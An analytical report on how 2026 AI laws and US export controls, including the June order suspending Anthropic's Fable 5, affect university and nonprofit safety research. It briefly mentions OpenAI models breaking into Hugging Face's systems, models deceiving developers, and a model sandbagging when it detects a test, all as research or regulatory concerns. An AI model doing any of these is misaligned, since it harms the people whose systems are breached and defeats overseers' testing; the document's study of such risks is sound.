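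South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, excludes AI used solely for national defence or security but has no general exemption for research. Its main duties fall on "AI business operators", which either develop AI and provide it to others or offer products or services that use it. Organisations and public bodies can be operators, so universities are not automatically exempt. But a laboratory that uses its model only internally should fall outside the definition.

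The Korean Act also has a size test for its safety duties on the most advanced systems. Under the enforcement decree, these duties start at 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions. Academic models are far below that. A university that offered a public chatbot might still have to tell users they were dealing with AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

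Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, does not exempt universities. It asks research institutions to pursue AI research, spread the results, train specialists and cooperate with government policy. The government must respect researchers' autonomy when it makes policy that affects universities. It can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to those involved, including research institutions, but the Act contains no fines. Researchers have little need for an exemption, although they must still obey Japan's other laws, such as those on personal data.

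### Comparing the three methods

An exemption for universities is the easiest of the three to check, at least for the institution's status, because anyone can look up accreditation without estimating training compute or judging how a model will be used. However, accreditation has little to do with how dangerous a model is or how able its developer is to comply. New York's method would exempt a university with thousands of advanced chips but leave out METR and EleutherAI, which do the same kind of work as many university laboratories, because they are not accredited universities.

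Extending the exemption to all nonprofits could let frontier developers qualify. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still controls the company. Legislators could limit the exemption to nonprofits that do scientific research, publish their results and don't sell access to frontier models. Authorities would then have to judge what each group does, which would be harder than checking accreditation alone.

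A company could try to abuse New York's exemption by paying a university to train a model and then buying it. The cost and the academic research condition make this unlikely for now. A company that initiated the training would itself be a frontier developer, so to avoid that status it would have to leave real control of the project to the university. But the scheme is more attractive than it was under the 2025 bill, which had a transfer clause that the law lacks. Restoring the clause would do little harm to genuine research. A better version would apply even if the university kept the right to use the model for research.

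Size tests currently protect far more groups than New York's exemption does. They exempt universities, nonprofits and independent researchers, wherever they are based. They are also fairly hard to evade, because a company can't avoid the revenue test by moving its training to a subsidiary. Their weakness is that they apply regardless of purpose, so a university that trained a very large model solely to study its dangers would have the same duties as a company that trained one to sell.

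The protection also depends on legislators keeping the thresholds high. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal to require independent audits, give regulators more power over model development and possibly limit the computing power that AI companies use. If legislators added these duties to the present Act without changing section 1426, universities in New York would be exempt from them, but a nonprofit above the threshold might not be. The exemption would matter much more, and excluding nonprofits from it would be harder to justify.

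Rules based on use exempt internal experiments by any group, including large companies and groups that train very large models. Under a rule like China's, a company could keep its most capable model in-house and remain exempt, even though a model can cause harm without being released, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Rules based on use also give academics the least certainty when they want to publish a model or let the public try it.

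Illinois's definition of "deploy" avoids some of these problems. It excuses developers from publishing a transparency report when they give others access to a model for research, but leaves their other duties in place, so a large company can't use it to escape the law. The exception applies whether the developer or recipient is a university, a nonprofit or a company. California and New York could add the same one-word exception to their laws with little loss of safety. This would help groups that share a frontier model with selected laboratories, but groups releasing the weights publicly would still need to stay below the compute threshold or file the report.

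## Export controls: when a researcher's access counts as an export

The EU's AI Act and the state laws regulate whoever develops or supplies a model. Under US export law, restrictions also depend on who receives the model, and a foreign student at an American university can count as a foreign recipient. The Commerce Department used this law to restrict two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Exports inside a laboratory

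The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules on exporting civilian technology that also has military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* contains the definitions that matter most to a laboratory, as they stood in August 2026.

Sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, so emailing model weights to a colleague in Toronto counts. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export," which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For a student who was born in Iran and later became a Canadian citizen, that country is Canada.

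"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person inspects something in a way that reveals it, or receives it in conversation or in writing. Explaining a controlled design to a foreign colleague at a whiteboard can be a release, but letting that colleague walk past a rack of servers is not, because it reveals no technology or source code.

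A foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected person such as a refugee. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* list students, scholars and researchers among the people the rules cover. A doctoral student on a student visa is a foreign person, and so is a postdoctoral researcher on a work visa, even after years in the country, but a colleague with a green card is not. Organisations incorporated abroad also count as foreign persons.

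Many deemed exports need no licence. Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends mainly on the item's classification and the destination. Items not on the list usually need a licence only for embargoed countries, blocked recipients or prohibited uses.

Two exclusions take most academic work out of the regulations. The first, in section 734.7, covers unclassified technology or software that has been "published", meaning that the public can get it, for example from a public website, without restrictions on sharing it further. It also covers a manuscript that researchers send to co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers, at home or abroad, if they intend it to become public once accepted.

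Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The definition does not depend on the type of institution, so the exclusion, unlike New York's exemption for universities, protects a nonprofit such as METR on the same terms as Columbia University.

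The fundamental research exclusion covers what a project produces, but not controlled technology that someone else supplies for it. This limit is important for safety research, which often studies other people's models.

### Prompts, weights and papers

Suppose an Indian doctoral student at an American university prompts a closed model through its API. The student receives only text, so on the traditional view this is not a release, and neither the company nor the university has exported anything. The same would be true if the student ran the experiment from Mumbai.

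The answer changes if the company lends the laboratory the weights of an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. Giving the student access to them is probably a deemed export to India, because the weights are neither published nor a result of the laboratory's own research. The University of California Office of the President warns its researchers that even fundamental research may require a licence if a confidentiality agreement covers export-controlled information. An outside evaluator could face the same problem without access to the weights if the developer shared internal documents explaining how it trained the model.

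Whether the student needs a licence depends on how Commerce classifies the weights. BIS no longer has a separate classification for model weights, so students from most countries probably don't need one now. But the department can impose a licence requirement on a particular model by letter, as it did in June. A laboratory that borrows weights should therefore ask the company for the weights' export classification before deciding who will work on the project. Storing properly encrypted weights is not an export, but knowingly giving a foreign student a password or other means to decrypt them requires the same authorisation as giving the student the weights.

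If the laboratory is in Oxford, sending the weights there is an ordinary export, and letting the Indian student use them in Oxford is a "deemed reexport" to India. The regulations exempt the deemed reexport if the university may lawfully have the weights and the United States would allow their export to India without an individual licence. Other exemptions cover only "permanent and regular" employees, which may exclude doctoral students.

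Open weights that a developer has posted for anyone to download and pass on count as published, so they fall outside the regulations whatever the downloader's nationality. The August 2026 text still controls certain published encryption software and files for making guns, but it has no such exception for AI models. Commerce would apparently have to change the regulations before it could restrict a model that was already openly available.

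A restricted release has a weaker claim to the exclusion for published software, which requires that the software be available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". A laboratory that approves each downloader individually or forbids redistribution has not clearly met that condition. A team that shares a deliberately deceptive model only with selected colleagues therefore cannot safely rely on the exclusion. In practice, it would have to depend on the weights not needing a licence for the countries concerned.

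The contract that funds a paper can remove its exemption from export controls. Suppose an AI company sponsors a university's evaluation of its model and may delete anything from the paper. Because the researchers are not free to publish, their results do not count as intended for publication, and the regulations can apply until the restriction ends. The company may still review the draft solely to stop it from accidentally revealing confidential information the company supplied, and may delay publication temporarily to protect a patent, without removing the exemption. A university should therefore refuse a clause that lets the sponsor remove embarrassing findings, though it can let the sponsor remove details of its training method.

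Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on the research team. So a university that kept foreign students off a project to satisfy a sponsor could bring the project's results under export control.

Losing the exclusion matters little for many safety studies. A table showing how often a chatbot flatters its users is hardly information needed to build or operate a controlled item, so it is probably not "technology". In research on cyberattacks or weapons, however, a responsible team may choose to withhold dangerous details, and the regulations apply to technology and software in research results once researchers decide to restrict them. If the withheld details are controlled technology, sharing them with a foreign member of the team could then require a licence. The exclusion therefore gives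 the clearest protection to teams that publish everything, even when withholding some details would be safer.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. According to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic supplied Mythos 5 only to a limited group of users.

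On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and one other model for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

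Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce had regularly sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, since it covered nearly all of humanity.

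The department cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. Officials believed that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic considered the reported weakness minor and objected that the same standard would stop almost every new model from every company.

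On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff negotiated with officials almost daily.

The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions were approved, including major companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version that ordinary researchers could use, remained unavailable.

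Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic planned to restore Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on protocols for future models. The department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

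In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, answered questions about the episode at a House committee hearing. S&P Global (2026) reported that other departments had not reviewed the order, which Kessler did not consider necessary for this kind of letter. Kessler attributed the decision to the government's own assessment of the risk of spreading the model, and added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary procedure in Executive Order 14409.

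### Effects on researchers

Public accounts of the shutdown contain very little about universities and nonprofits. There seems to be no detailed report of the order stopping an academic safety project, and neither Anthropic nor Commerce appears to have published how many foreign employees lost access.

The best-documented complaints came from cybersecurity. AI Village, a group that has organised red-teaming events at the DEF CON hacker conference, helped to draft the open letter of 14 June. In its statement *On Fable and Export Controls*, the group argued that many independent and open-source developers rely on AI coding agents to fix flaws quickly, and that many of these developers are not US citizens. It concluded that removing the models did more harm than good to security. This is evidence about people who defend software, and only indirectly about people who study models.

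The lack of reports does not show that such an order is harmless. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few laboratories could have built a study around it. Researchers could switch to other models, and the ban lasted less than three weeks. An order against a model that laboratories had used for a year would probably do far more damage, because they could no longer repeat or extend their experiments on it.

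Some safety work must have stopped for at least a few days. Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. As a foreign government body, the institute would have needed Commerce's permission to keep testing. Anthropic's account of the order mentions no exception for testers. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees presumably worked on safety too. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that even a control limited to the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The letter of 26 June, two weeks after the first order, removed that obstacle for Anthropic's staff.

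The 26 June arrangement would also have been awkward for universities if it had lasted. It covered the "foreign national employees" of approved organisations, and a foreign doctoral student on a fellowship might not be an employee. A university could have kept such students off the project, but under Berkeley Lab's reading of the rules, the project would have lost its fundamental research exclusion by accepting a limit based on citizenship.

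Universities would also have found it hard to comply with a lasting ban. Greenberg Traurig advised organisations to check whether foreign staff could reach the models indirectly, for instance through an internal tool that automatically sends requests to the newest version. Many laboratories run their evaluations through such shared software. They would have had to find out the immigration status of everyone who used it, or give up the model as Anthropic's customers did.

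### Whether use through an interface is a release

Commerce's first letter covered both sending the models out of the country and releasing them to foreign nationals. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the second, known as a deemed export, and argues that ordinary use does not qualify. A deemed export requires the release of technology or source code, and a release must reveal something. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not enough. A person who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers. The essay adds that BIS has classified cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside the regulations.

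The Commerce Department has not published a full legal defence. According to the essay, the department will probably rely on the risk of distillation. If users can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, access might amount to handing over the model.

The essay answers by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to something like the source, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. The essay argues that the possibility of laborious extraction should not turn access to a model into a release either.

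This comparison works well for a foreign student in Boston but less well for one in Berlin, because sending object code abroad is still an export. For users abroad, Anthropic has a simpler argument that the weights stay on its servers and only a reply crosses the border. The distillation theory also does not adequately support the June order. It might justify limiting how many questions one customer can ask, but an evaluation of a few thousand prompts is far too small to copy a frontier model.

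The essay suggests that Anthropic could also have invoked the exclusion for published software, since it had distributed Fable 5 so widely. This defence is hard to reconcile with the company's best argument, that using a model reveals nothing of it, because then the public never received the model and Anthropic never published it. But Anthropic could use the defence as a fallback if a court held that access does release the model. It could then argue that it had sold this access to anyone who wanted it, and that the regulations count unrestricted subscriptions as a form of publication. This would not help with Mythos 5, which the public could not buy, and terms of use that restrict what customers do with a model's output might weaken the argument even for Fable 5.

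Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, is more sympathetic to the government and calls its legal authority plausible. Rozenshtein separates three things that an order might control: the weights, the model's answers, and any use of the model. A control on weights is the easiest to justify but would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. A ban on all foreign use is the hardest to justify because remote access has not traditionally counted as an export. Rozenshtein points out that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the controls to foreign remote access. The House would have had less reason to pass it if the law already covered such access.

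Rozenshtein's alternative theory is that a model's answer may itself be "technology" if it explains how to build or operate something that the regulations control, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. The release would then be clear, because the user receives the answer. The government could defend a complete ban as a precaution if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers.

The *Harvard Law Review* essay objects that Commerce's letter named the two models but did not identify particular answers or the controlled items those answers would help build. An answer that no one has requested is also only potential technology, and BIS has taken the position that potential access is not a release. These objections seem strong against the June order but would be weaker against a narrower order that listed specific kinds of dangerous output.

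Such a narrower order would spare most academic use of AI but could seriously affect safety research. A linguist who asks a model about grammar receives nothing that the regulations control, but a red team that tries to make the model produce a working cyberattack may receive something they do control. Any foreign member of the team would then receive a deemed export. The fundamental research exclusion might protect the work if the team intended to publish the attack, but a careful team would not intend to publish it.

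The department's authority is also in doubt. The letter applied to nationals of every country, but it cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Commerce had never used that power before, according to an export control expert quoted by Reuters. The *Harvard Law Review* essay concludes that the Treasury's sanctions powers would have been an even weaker basis for the order, partly because Congress has barred their use against "informational materials".

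In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for the government, arguing that the controls have always covered intangible technology and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical merits later. This is a reasonable argument for acting quickly when an export is about to happen, but it assumes that foreign use is an export, which is the point in dispute.

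Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order and argued, among other things, that the models were informational materials (The Next Web, 2026). Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic's models became available again, so no judge ruled on whether access is an export. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from the firm that represented Legion, confirms the dismissal.

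Under the regulations as they stood in June, the stronger argument is that ordinary use is not a release, but this gives researchers limited reassurance. The licence requirement applied to Anthropic, which complied within hours. A university that wanted to challenge a similar order would have to sue over someone else's model, and the government could end the case by lifting the order before a judgment, leaving the question unresolved.

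### Controls on chips and weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the diffusion rule. It required licences to export advanced chips to most of the world and put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The control on weights applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and excluded open-weight models. It would therefore hardly have affected models that small research groups trained themselves, but it could have affected a group that wanted to obtain a frontier company's weights.

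Under the diffusion rule, a buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could receive the equivalent of about 1,700 H100 chips a year without an individual licence. The Biden administration expected this allowance for small orders to help universities and research organisations. At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips could perform about 2×10^25 operations in a year, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Almost every academic group would have stayed within the allowance, but a national supercomputer might not have. The Swiss machine that trained Apertus has more than 10,000 advanced chips, and Switzerland was not among the close allies that the rule largely exempted.

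On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to start, Commerce announced that it would not enforce them and would rescind the rule. Many accounts, including the *Harvard Law Review* essay, treat that announcement as the rescission. But GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found a year later in its decision *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps to remove it. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

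The classification for weights was therefore still in the regulations when Commerce wrote to Anthropic in June 2026. According to the essay, the department probably could not have used a classification because it had rescinded the relevant rule. The department could have tried to revive it, but that would not have solved its main legal problem, because a control on weights does not apply to people who only send prompts.

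The classification remained until the interim final rule of November 2026 removed it. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported that the rule also closes a gap that let Chinese companies remotely use advanced American chips despite U.S. restrictions on selling them to China. The rule does not settle whether a foreigner who prompts a finished model has received an export.

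US export controls now place few limits on a university in London or Tokyo. It can download published weights and use American models through an API, unless Commerce sends another letter like the one of 12 June. It can generally buy advanced chips without an individual US licence. If it borrows unreleased weights from an American company, the regulations still apply to them abroad, so it must check which of its staff and students may use them.

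US suppliers need a licence to send the most advanced chips to a university in Beijing, and the university would probably count as a Chinese entity under the November rule if it tried to rent them in another country. Several Chinese universities, including Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, are also on Commerce's Entity List of foreign organisations subject to extra licence requirements. They can still download published model weights, which the regulations don't cover, so a company's decision to publish weights may matter more to safety researchers there than any research exclusion in American law.

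## Licensing and government review before release

The export order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to seek a licence for models it had already built. Developers normally don't need permission to release a model inside the United States, but the White House has set up a voluntary review for the most capable models, and three proposals in Congress would make outside checks compulsory. Few small research groups would have to submit their own models. These schemes mainly affect them by determining who can study a company's model before its public release and how long everyone else has to wait.

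### Licences and weaker controls

Under a licensing system, a developer may not release a model until an authority gives permission. A notification duty is weaker, because the developer must tell the authority about the model but can release it without waiting for an answer. With voluntary testing, the developer can choose whether to let the government examine the model. Some authorities instead have the power to stop a release, and the model stays available unless they use it.

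The EU's AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets or will meet the systemic-risk threshold, but the provider can release the model without approval. The Commission can later require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. California, New York and Illinois also let developers deploy a new frontier model without approval, once they have published a transparency report on it. China's security assessment for publicly available services that could influence opinion is closer to a licence.

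US export law uses licences for exports, not for releases as such, although the June order ended up cutting off American users too.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the classified benchmark and consults other officials to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also told agencies to design the voluntary framework for early access, under which a developer can first ask whether its model is covered.

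News reports such as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describe the government's access as starting 30 days before public release. Under the White House order, however, the government may have the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to "other trusted partners". The public gets the model after those partners, whose period of access has no set length.

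The benchmark measures only cyber abilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The review would not cover a model that was unusually good at deceiving its users but mediocre at hacking, so it leaves out much of what safety researchers study.

The order's explicit denial of mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), applies only to the section on frontier models. Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, and Commerce used one of them against Anthropic ten days after the order was signed. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had already given the government a preview of the model and worked with officials to reduce the risks.

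Lawyers therefore doubt that the review is voluntary in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", and HSF Kramer argue that the threat of sudden export controls makes declining it risky. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, instead criticised the order for still allowing companies to release powerful models. Both criticisms can be right, because a company may legally decline the review and release its model, but it then risks an export-control order that it could have spent a month trying to avoid.

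### The August framework and GPT-5.6

Administration officials discussed the finished framework with AI companies on 4 August. According to Ramkumar (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, the government asks to review a model only if it is closed, American and among the best at cybersecurity and hacking. Open-weight models from US companies are therefore exempt. People familiar with the framework expected it to affect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but possibly not Meta or SpaceX, and thought that companies and officials might disagree about which models were state of the art.

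Under the exemption, a university that studies open weights can download them without waiting for a federal review, but the government may not have tested the model first. This gap is odd from a safety point of view, since a company cannot recall open weights after discovering a serious problem. The exemption is much easier to defend if open models remain well behind the best closed ones in cyber ability than if they catch up.

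The administration had intervened informally in a release before the framework was ready. In late June, Politico and other outlets reported that it had asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model first to a smaller group of approved organisations while officials assessed security concerns. HSF Kramer, who summarise these reports, do not name the organisations, and it is unconfirmed whether they included any university or nonprofit. Ramkumar adds that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration completed the framework.

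The better-documented early releases went mostly to other kinds of organisation. HSF Kramer describe the first users of Anthropic's Mythos, in April, as a few dozen cybersecurity vendors, major technology companies and the US government. The list that Commerce approved on 26 June also included large companies and government agencies. This does not prove that officials turned researchers away. The stated aim was to fix software before attackers could exploit it, and a company that maintains an operating system can help with that more than a laboratory that studies deception.

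### Three proposals in Congress

As of 5 December 2026, none of the three main federal proposals is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table is based on the article's comparison of the latest versions.

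| Proposal | Control before release | Who evaluates the models | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards, but a power to block | Independent verification organisations | Revision of a July bill |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Licence | Independent verification organisations | New Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government testing against federal standards, and a power to block | Government evaluators inside the companies | Discussion draft |

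Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing system. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Events since June partly support that, since they show strong pressure on particular companies. However, a company that released a covered model without review would break the law under Schiff's bill but would not violate the executive order.

The FRONTIER Act has the best-documented triggers, though the figures come from the July version. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to make transparency and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a developer would count as "large" if it also had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development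 spending over 36 months. Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. According to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), the very largest developers would also have to hire licensed verification organisations for continuing assessments.

A rich university would face much lighter rules under these tests than under California's. Stanford's revenue is far above $50 million, but it would stay in the lightest tier because a single training run at the threshold would cost about $140 million in rented computing, well short of $1 billion.

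The July bill also had a sensible provision for safety testing. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a model's deception of its developer counts as a critical safety incident only if it occurs "outside a designed evaluation" and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A red team that provoked such deception in a test would not create a reportable incident.

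Trahan released a summary of the revised bill on 19 November. Obernolte is no longer a formal sponsor, and the new version drops the July version's limits on new state laws about transparency, audits and incident reports.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before release. The regulator could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. Most other measures would start only after 18 months, so they would not apply until mid-2028 even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027. In their November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise civil penalties and describe the federal rules as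 a minimum on which states could build.

Neither that statement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions an exemption for academic or nonprofit research. If the final laws had none, small groups would depend on the thresholds to exclude them, as they do in California. A research exemption would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because a laboratory that trained a covered model would need permission before sharing it with anyone.

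### Would licensing harm small research groups?

One argument is that licensing and pre-release review would hinder academic and nonprofit safety research. A licence application has large fixed costs, which small developers can least afford. Review delays the date when outside researchers can start work, and until then a company shares its model with organisations on an approved list, which is likely to favour big ones. Companies may also publish fewer model weights if each release needs permission. Together, these effects could mean that only the developers and a few selected partners can study the best models.

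Application costs would weigh more heavily on small developers, but with triggers as high as those in the July FRONTIER Act, this objection has almost no force for academic developers. Suppose that an application takes $2 million in documentation, security work and legal fees. That is 0.2% of a company's $1 billion development budget, but it would more than double the expenses of a nonprofit whose training run cost $1.6 million. A run of that size, however, uses only about one-eightieth of the 10^26 operations at which the Act would have begun to apply. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, includes a statement praising the bill for sparing smaller innovators by tying coverage to substantial research spending.

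That concern would apply again if the thresholds were lowered, and Restrepo notes that the regulator could adjust the July bill's thresholds by rule. Whatever the compute threshold, a nonprofit of any size that wanted to work as an official verifier under that bill would itself need a licence. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions creates the office responsible for this system. If the office were slow to start, evaluators might wait for their licences while the start date for developers' duties approached.

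A month's delay before release is short compared with the time most academic papers take, and someone may use that month to find a fault while the company can still correct it. The SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities could also give researchers longer to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. However, only people with early access benefit from the extra time before release, and other laboratories just start later.

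Refusing a licence would be more serious than delaying it. If a licence controls only public release, a company could keep using a rejected model internally while outside researchers never saw it. Independent scientists might then know least about the most dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act partly avoids this problem because it covers internal use, though its evaluators would work for the government.

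The worry about approved lists is better founded, because officials who must choose quickly will tend to pick organisations they already know and that have security staff, and a four-person nonprofit has neither advantage. The usual reply is that compulsory evaluation would create paid work for independent testers. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on outside verifiers, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

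A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers takes a similar approach. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The companies could pay them, provided that payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". That condition would stop a company from paying a bonus for a good result, but would not by itself stop it from hiring a more lenient evaluator the following year.

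Paid roles as verifiers would probably help established evaluators such as METR, but they would do little for a doctoral student with an unusual idea about how models hide their abilities, because a verifier has to carry out the assessments the law prescribes. The SAFE AI Act offers outside groups even less, because it gives the main testing job to the government.

Some safety nonprofits nevertheless want stricter rules. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), FAR.AI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. The letter is good evidence that the sector does not see regulation in general as a threat, though some signatories might win work as auditors. It is weaker evidence about licensing, which it does not request. Schiff likewise argued first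 for independent monitors inside the companies, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), and added the licence in the December bill.

The replies are least convincing on open weights. A regulator can suspend access to a closed model after approving it, but not to an open one, so it has good reason to demand more evidence for open models or refuse them. A high threshold protects the small models that nonprofits publish themselves, but not the supply of large models that laboratories get from companies. Developers already argue that legal risk could make them withhold weights, as the AI Alliance's campaign in New York showed. The August exemption removes this pressure for now, but it is part of a voluntary framework that officials could change, and a licensing law would need its own exemption.

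Whether a licensing law should restrict the release of open model weights depends on what the model can do. If a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon, keeping its weights private would be well worth the loss of some interpretability research. For a model without such abilities, the same restriction would greatly hinder researchers and protect hardly anyone. The law could reduce the harm to research by letting a company share a refused or pending model with qualified research groups under secure conditions. Without that provision, small groups would suffer mainly from having fewer models to study, even if none of them ever had to apply for a licence.

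### A nonprofit and the 30-day review

Suppose a company gives the government an unreleased model on 1 March and plans to share it with trusted partners on 31 March. A nonprofit wants to find out whether the model deliberately performs badly when it detects a test. The nonprofit would like to start on 5 March, so that the company has time to fix any fault before sharing the model.

The nonprofit may not know that the review is happening, because the order does not require the company or the government to announce it. It also cannot demand access, because under Section 5(c) the order creates no right enforceable against the government or anyone else. The agencies hold the model under confidentiality and nondisclosure terms, so they could not simply pass it on. Any benchmark results they shared with researchers would concern cyber abilities and not answer the nonprofit's question.

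Becoming a trusted partner would probably not get the nonprofit access by 5 March either, because partners get access after the government. The nonprofit would also have to persuade the company and officials that its study promotes "secure innovation" or protects critical infrastructure. It has a respectable argument, because a model that hides its abilities could mislead the people who test it for cyber risks. But the order sets out no application procedure and no right to reasons for a refusal.

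The nonprofit's best route is a contract with the company. The order does not forbid developers from letting an evaluator test a model during the government's 30 days. The company might hesitate, because giving the nonprofit access on 5 March could look like an early release to a partner, and it would probably check with officials first. It could reasonably describe the nonprofit as part of its own testing before release. The nonprofit would then work under the company's confidentiality terms and might have to withhold its results until the model was public.

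The team should ask for API access if that is enough for the study. If the team has foreign members and needs the weights, it should settle any export questions before 5 March, or it could lose much of the month to paperwork.

If the company refuses, the nonprofit must wait until 31 March for a place among the partners, or later for public release. The proposed laws would not necessarily improve its chances. Under the FRONTIER or MONITOR Act, it could seek work as a verifier or join an organisation that already was one. Under the SAFE AI Act, the government's own evaluators would do the testing, and the nonprofit would again need an invitation. If the model were American and open-weight, the August framework would involve no review, and the nonprofit could begin at the same time as everyone else, when the company published the weights.

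## Disclosure duties: what they ask of small groups and what they reveal to them

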